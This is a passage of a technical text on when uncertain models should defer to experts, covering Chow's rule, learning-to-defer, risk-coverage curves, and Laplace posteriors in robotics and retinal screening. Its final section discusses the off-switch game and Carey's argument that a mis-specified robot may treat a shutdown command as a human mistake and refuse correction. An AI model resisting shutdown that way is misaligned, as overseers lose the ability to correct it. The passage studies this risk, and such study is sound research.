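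They also tested the method on eight real data sets with 20 random splits each. This is close to the direct test that the adapter comparisons lack, because calibration sets the overall width for every method, so the methods differ only in how they allocate width between inputs. Adding the posterior variance to $h^2(x)$ made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average. It improved the interval score, which combines width with a penalty for misses, by 1.1% overall and by 1.8% in the 20% of cases farthest from the training data. Constant-width intervals were 17% wider than those based on $h^2(x)$ alone, so the learned noise level accounted for far more of the improvement than the weight posterior did.

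## When a model should defer

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it changes what somebody does. One common use is deferral, in which a system passes a case to a person or another system instead of acting on its own answer. The system should defer often enough to prevent avoidable errors, but not so often that it wastes the time of the people who check the cases.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a deferral costs $d$. If the model's answer is wrong with probability $p$, answering costs $p$ on average and deferring costs $d$. The system should therefore defer when

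$$p>d.$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input. We can apply it to the two inputs used earlier to explain moderated outputs, which had the same logit of 3 but logit variances of 0.25 and 4. With $d=0.1$, the decisions are as follows:

| Logit variance | Plain error probability | Decision | Moderated error probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
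| 0.25 | 0.047 | Answer | 0.054 | Answer |
| 4 | 0.047 | Answer | 0.133 | Defer |

If the moderated probability is correct, deferring the second input saves 0.033 on average.

This calculation treats the cost of deferral as fixed. If the expert who receives the case is wrong 10% of the time and charges 0.05 per query, deferring costs $0.10+0.05=0.15$ on average. The threshold then rises to 0.15, so the model should keep the second input instead of deferring it.

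The two kinds of error may also have different losses. Suppose that a screening programme assigns a loss of 10 to a missed disease, 1 to a false alarm and 0.3 to a deferral. If the probability of disease is $q$, the expected loss is $10q$ for reporting "healthy" and $1-q$ for reporting "diseased". The system should report "healthy" when $q$ is below 0.03, report "diseased" when $q$ is above 0.7, and defer in between. At a plain probability of 0.02, the system reports "healthy". If the logit behind that probability has a variance of 4, moderation raises the probability to 0.081 and the system defers.

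These examples suggest an argument for using a weight posterior to decide when to defer:

1. A system should defer when that has a lower expected cost than answering.
2. Calculating the expected cost requires probabilities that hold for the cases at hand.
3. A network's plain probabilities ignore the uncertainty in its weights, so they miss some of the cases that it should defer.
4. A Gaussian posterior with Gauss–Newton curvature measures that uncertainty.

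All four steps are open to objections, and the evidence for the last two is weaker than the examples suggest.

### The expert's advantage

Chow's rule with a fixed $d$ assumes that the expert is equally reliable on every case, but some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that a model has an error probability of 0.3 on each of two photographs and that asking an expert adds 0.05 to the expected loss. The first photograph is blurred, and the expert would also be wrong with probability 0.3. Deferring would give an expected loss of 0.35, so the model should answer. The second shows a condition that was missing from the training data, but the expert would be wrong with probability only 0.02. Deferring would give an expected loss of 0.07, so the model should defer.

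The model's error probability is the same for the blurred photograph and the photograph of the rare condition, so it cannot distinguish them. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts might, because the blur affects the expert too, while the gap in the training data may affect only the model. This is a good reason to want a weight posterior, but the split is only an indirect guide to how much better the expert would do. The expert may never have seen the rare condition either, or may be able to take a sharper photograph.

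Learning to defer avoids this guesswork by estimating the expert's performance from data. Madras and colleagues studied it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe the standard version, in which a router sends each input $x$ to the expert with the lowest expected cost:

$$r(x)=\arg\min_j\Bigl\{\mathbb E\bigl[\psi(e_j(x),y)\mid x\bigr]+\beta_j\Bigr\}.$$

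Here $e_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s answer, $\psi$ is the loss if the true answer is $y$, and $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee (not a noise precision). The model can be one of the experts, with a fee of zero. If the only other expert's expected cost is constant across inputs, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

To train the router, a program records the cost $c_j$ of each expert's answer on labelled examples and minimises

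$$\sum_j(C-c_j)\bigl(-\log\pi_j(x)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the router's softmax probability for expert $j$ and $C$ is an upper limit on the cost. Cheaper experts get larger weights, so training raises their probabilities. Montreuil and colleagues prove that if the average training objective is within $u$ of its minimum over the whole population, the router's average cost is within $2\sqrt{Cu}$ of the best possible. With $C=1$ and $u=0.01$ this allows an excess cost of 0.2, which is twice the cost of a deferral in the first example. The guarantee is therefore informative only for a router that is very close to optimal.

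The expert's average accuracy is not enough for this calculation, because the expert and the model may fail on the same cases. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability 0.2, and the expert is wrong with probability 0.1 when the model is right and 0.6 when the model is wrong. The expert's total error probability is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$, the same as the model's, so asking the expert incurs the fee without reducing the chance of error.

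They use such conditional error rates for a harder problem where the system also chooses what extra information to acquire for the expert. Multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information can lead to the wrong expert. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But with exponential losses, the product is $2\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}=0.6$ for the first expert and $2\sqrt{0.20\times0.20}=0.4$ for the second, so the second is chosen. The first expert's product is higher because it includes the 0.90 penalty for an option that nobody would use.

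Learning to defer needs a record of the expert's answers on labelled cases, which many organisations do not have. The router also learns from a finite number of cases, so its estimates of the expert's advantage can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Part of the problem of weight uncertainty therefore moves into the router.

### Risk–coverage curves

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is most confident about and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is usually the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. At full coverage, the risk is the ordinary error rate. If the confidence scores are useful, the risk falls as the model defers more cases.

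The two well-calibrated models from the discussion of calibration error are both right on 80% of questions, but their curves differ. One is equally confident about every question, so its confidence can't be used to choose which questions to defer, and its risk stays at 20%. For the other, deferring the half of the questions with the lowest confidence lowers the risk from 20% to 2%.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so it cannot improve the curve, although it can change which cases exceed a fixed cost threshold. Moderation can change the order because it shrinks the logits of some inputs more than others.

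Risk–coverage curves reward a score for detecting ambiguity as well as ignorance. Suppose that a model faces 100 cases of three kinds:

| Kind of case | Number | Model's error rate | Expert's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 2% | 2% |
| Ambiguous | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar to the model | 20 | 40% | 5% |

At full coverage the model makes 17.2 errors on average. Deferring either the 20 ambiguous cases or the 20 unfamiliar ones lowers the risk on the remaining 80 to 11.5%. But the expert also gets 8 of the ambiguous cases wrong, so deferring those leaves the total at 17.2 errors, while deferring the unfamiliar cases reduces it to 10.2.

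A fairer test therefore counts the errors of the model and the expert together. Some studies do this but assume that the expert is always right. This assumption brings the problem back, because a perfect expert also resolves ambiguous cases.

### Robots that hand over to a stronger policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested deferral to an imperfect expert. They used SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated household tasks. Before each attempt, an uncertainty score determined whether the robot would use its own policy or a stronger "supervisor" policy. The supervisor succeeded in 78–81% of attempts. The robot's own policy succeeded in 24% when it had seen demonstrations of only three of the tasks, and in about half after more training.

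Their uncertainty score does not use a posterior over the policy's weights. It is the variance of a Gaussian process, calculated from the policy's embedding $z$ (its internal representation of the situation) and the embeddings $Z$ of the training demonstrations:

$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}k(Z,z).$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings, $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities between all the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Replacing $k$ with $j(x)^{\top}j(x')/\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with $1/\beta$ turns $u$ into exactly the linearised variance under the Gauss–Newton posterior, $j(x)^{\top}A^{-1}j(x)$. Laplace measures similarity by comparing the gradients of outputs, while Keller and colleagues use distances between embeddings.

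The table gives the improvement in combined success over random referral, as a fraction of the improvement from an ideal ranking made in hindsight. The first column of results is for ranking all the attempts together, and the second is for ranking them within each task, after ten rounds of further training.

| Score | Across tasks | Within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process variance, action embeddings | 0.51 | 0.11 |
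| Gaussian-process variance, input embeddings | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of its language tokens | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 |

Across tasks, scores that measure a lack of training data did much better than scores that measure the spread of one policy's outputs. This supports the claim that a plain output probability can fail to reflect a model's ignorance. But counting the demonstrations for each task did just as well, so the test mostly measured how well a score identified tasks with little training data. Within a task, every score was close to random, partly because the same starting position could lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

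In a second experiment, Keller and colleagues changed the inputs within each task, for example by rephrasing the instruction or blacking out a camera. They had trained the supervisor on these changes. The within-task result rose to 0.46 for the variance on action embeddings and 0.40 for the two-policy disagreement. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the robot's policy in none, so handing over helped. When something hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's policy, so a score that correctly detected the unfamiliar image would have led to the wrong decision.

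### Probabilities for the case at hand

Chow's rule needs an error probability for each case, but calibration only concerns averages. If a model gives every patient an error probability of 0.08 and its overall error rate is 8%, it might be wrong on 5% of the patients in a large group and 35% of those in a group one-ninth the size. With $d=0.1$, the model answers every case, although it should defer the smaller group. A posterior over the weights helps if the smaller group was rare in the training data and the model's features distinguish it. If the group was common but its training labels were often wrong, the posterior may be narrow and fail to reveal the error.

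Organisations often defer a fixed share of cases, starting with the most uncertain. This requires a good ranking of cases by uncertainty, but not exact probabilities. It fixes the workload but not the error rate, which can rise if cases get harder because the system still answers the same share of them.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether a scan led to kidney injury. The system accepted or escalated each audit using the agent's stated confidence, with no posterior over weights. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a 76% reliability target on held-out cases, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet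 5 needed 29.6%.

Both figures are surprisingly high, since a perfect reviewer who checked cases at random would need to see only about 12% of them to raise accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The extra review must come from some combination of imperfect reviewers, the margin needed for statistical confidence, and stated confidence being a poor guide to errors, but whatever the mix, stated confidence was an inefficient way to find the wrong answers.

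When an agent takes many steps, good calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated and 95% confident at each of ten steps. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time, but if they all occur in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors were linked along real runs of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

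### Deferral without a weight posterior

A threshold on the model's own output probabilities needs no posterior and hardly any extra computation, so any Bayesian method has to improve on it. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used such a threshold to pass decisions from a small language model to a large one. At each step of a simulated household task, the small model proposes an action, and the program computes

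$$U=-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

the average negative log probability of the action's $L$ tokens. If $U$ exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. They set the threshold on 100 practice episodes, aiming for about five calls to the large model per episode.

The system matched the large model's success rate on the household tasks while deferring about 15% of the steps. It also beat random deferral with every pair of models tested. Running a model with 80 billion weights on all 400 test episodes cost \$9. Deferring its uncertain steps to a model with 480 billion weights raised the cost to \$15, and using the larger model throughout cost \$52.

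The token probabilities were only moderately good at detecting mistakes. On 2,411 steps that another language model had labelled as correct or incorrect, a wrong action had a higher $U$ than a right one 68% of the time. Deferral may still have worked because the large model could repair many mistakes later in the episode. In the household tasks, most calls to the large model came late, when the small model was already struggling. Late calls would help less in a task where an early mistake can't be undone.

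A model can average its predictions over something other than its weights. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, built a system that recommends drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda. The language model's weights stay fixed, but it repeatedly revises written instructions after comparing its recommendations with local doctors' prescriptions. The system keeps five versions of the instructions and averages their recommendations. Each version's share of the average is proportional to $\exp(\ell/5)$, where $\ell$ is the log probability that the version gives to the validation cases.

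Dividing by 5 keeps one version from dominating the average, which is the problem that led Thodberg to weight his networks equally. Averaging raised agreement with the doctor's prescription from 66% to 70% in one group of patients and from 73% to 75% in another. The system could handle the half of the cases it was most confident about with 95% precision, and the most confident quarter with 99%. These figures measure agreement with the treating doctor, not whether the drugs worked, so a mistake the doctor and the system share counts as a success.

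### Weight uncertainty in image segmentation

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, so they can defer individual pixels. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) compared two uncertainty scores for a network that finds blood vessels in photographs of the retina. One came from 30 runs per image with Monte Carlo dropout, which roughly approximates a weight posterior. The other used no posterior and measured how much the network's outputs varied across six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

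| Score and rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate before | Error rate on accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, one threshold for all images | 33.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Dropout, separate threshold per image | 25.0% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Dropout combined with closeness to 50% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Flips and rotations, one threshold for all images | 13.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Flips and rotations, separate threshold per image | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
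| Flips and rotations combined with closeness to 50% | 12.1% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

With a separate threshold for each image, the system deferred a quarter of the pixels. These contained about 85% of the errors when it used flips and rotations, and 57% when it used dropout. Maganti describes the first result as removing about 80% of the errors, but 80% is the fall in the error rate on accepted pixels. A person still has to correct the errors in the deferred pixels.

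The comparison puts the dropout posterior at a disadvantage because its score, mutual information, ignores ambiguity that all the runs agree on. Samplawski and colleagues used this measure of disagreement to choose examples for labelling. Most errors in this task lie on edges and thin vessels, where ambiguity is likely to be common. Multiplying the dropout score by a factor that is largest for probabilities near 50% reduced the errors further while deferring a third as many pixels, as one would expect if detecting ambiguity improves results on this test.

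Maganti gives the ordinary network an error-detection score of 0.5, the same as guessing, which is the score it would get if its uncertainty were the same for every pixel. But the network's probabilities vary between pixels, and the natural baseline would have been to defer the pixels whose probabilities are nearest to 50%. Without that baseline, the study shows that flips and rotations outperform this form of dropout, but not that either method outperforms a simple threshold on the network's probabilities.

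### Laplace posteriors in retinal screening

Detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, is a standard test for deferral because a missed case is much more serious than a false alarm. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) sets out a common test. For each referral rate, the model refers the images it is least certain about to an expert, and researchers measure its performance on the rest. The test uses familiar images, images from a different source and a mixture of both. On the mixture, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates should refer the unfamiliar images first.

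Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, used a variational weight posterior for this task and asked which diagnosis the uncertainty concerned. They split the mutual information into a contribution from each class $k$,

$$C_k(x)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\mathbb E[p_k]},$$

where the mean and variance are over networks drawn from the posterior. A severe diagnosis whose probability is 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, contributes 0.01. So does a common diagnosis with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, although its variance is 25 times as large. The division keeps uncertainty about a rare diagnosis from disappearing in the total.

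When Toure and Stephens chose which cases to defer by the contributions of the severe grades, their summary measure of missed severe cases was 34.7% lower than with mutual information and 56.2% lower than with variance. All these scores come from the same posterior, so the improvement shows the value of focusing the score on the severe grades rather than the value of the posterior. They also conclude that the quality of the posterior approximation matters at least as much as the choice of score.

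Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, included a Laplace approximation. RETFound is a large network that other researchers trained on retinal images. Mardhani froze it and compared several last layers, including one with a diagonal Laplace posterior. Another, in the style of a method called SNGP, passes RETFound's features through fixed random functions and estimates a diagonal precision from the results, which makes it a close relative of diagonal Laplace. On 366 validation images from the APTOS data set, of which 154 showed disease that needed referral, the results without any deferral were:

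| Last layer | Missed cases | False alarms | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 17 | 27 | 0.035 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 17 | 27 | 0.019 |
| Laplace, version with lowest validation loss | 21 | 17 | 0.097 |
| Laplace, version chosen for sensitivity | 8 | 30 | 0.090 |
| Variational, version chosen for sensitivity | 6 | 33 | 0.032 |
| SNGP-style, version chosen for sensitivity | 3 | 30 | 0.029 |

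The Laplace posterior made slightly fewer errors than the softmax layer but had by far the largest calibration error, averaging nearly 0.1. That is as large as the penalty for deferring in the first example, so applying Chow's rule directly to these probabilities would be risky. The diagonal form may be partly responsible, since it can overstate the variance of an output.

The table does not show how well the Laplace posterior ranks cases for deferral, and Mardhani's referral results are for the variational and SNGP-style layers. The SNGP-style layer is the closer substitute for the Laplace posterior. When it deferred the most uncertain fifth of the APTOS images, it missed no cases among the rest and was right on 95% of them. However, it had missed only three cases before deferral, so the reduction in missed cases is based on three images.

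A lower threshold on the probability of disease also eliminated the missed cases, but it produced 67 false alarms. Mardhani considers deferral clinically preferable because far fewer of the accepted cases are false alarms. However, if a specialist sees every flagged or deferred patient, the lower threshold sends 221 patients to the specialist. The reported accuracy and specificity imply that deferral sends 216 (73 deferred and 143 flagged). Most of the benefit then disappears unless checking a deferred image takes less work than examining a flagged patient.

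Mardhani then applied the same SNGP-style layer, without retraining, to 1,878 images from another data set, DDR. It missed 616 cases. Deferring the fifth of images with the highest entropy left 519 missed cases among the accepted images, which was worse than the roughly 493 expected from deferring a random fifth. Deferring by variance left 478, only slightly better than chance. The features and the last layer were both poorly suited to the new images, and the posterior uncertainty barely reflected this.

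A variational last layer trained on DDR itself did better. It missed 129 cases before deferral and 72 after deferring the fifth of the images where its averaged prediction was least confident. Choosing the images by mutual information, which isolates epistemic uncertainty, left 83 missed cases. Using only epistemic uncertainty made deferral worse, at least on a measure that includes only the model's errors and not the expert's.

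The first step of the argument for a Gauss–Newton posterior is thus well supported, once the expected cost includes the expert's errors, but the later steps are weaker. The robot experiments show that measuring a lack of training data can help, but they used a different posterior variance. The closest evidence on Laplace uncertainty comes from retinal screening, where the results were encouraging on familiar images but poor on unfamiliar ones, for which deferring correctly matters most. A convincing test would compare the Laplace posterior with a plain softmax threshold on shifted data, at the same referral rate, and count the expert's errors too.

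### Uncertainty about what people want

Deferral also appears in an argument about whether AI systems would let people correct them or switch them off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that is uncertain how valuable an action would be to a person. If the value is $u$, the robot can act and gain $\mathbb E[u]$ on average, switch itself off and gain 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows $u$ and permits the action only when $u$ is positive gives waiting an average value of

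$$\mathbb E[\max(u,0)]\ge\max\bigl(\mathbb E[u],0\bigr).$$

Suppose the robot gives $u$ a 60% chance of being 2 and a 40% chance of being −2. Acting is worth 0.4 on average, and waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 1.2. As in Chow's rule, the benefit of waiting depends on the person's reliability. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $1.2-2\varepsilon$, which is better than acting only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. If the robot is certain that $u=2$, waiting has no benefit even with a perfect person, and any delay or chance of human error makes acting look better.

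The main objection is that the robot must give the truth some probability. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in describing the possible human preferences removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. If its model gives no probability to the person's actual wishes, the robot can become certain of something false and treat the command as the person's mistake. A posterior over weights does not help if every setting of the weights shares the same false assumption. More data would then make the robot more certain and less willing to accept correction, just as more points on a curve narrowed the error bars around the wrong straight line.
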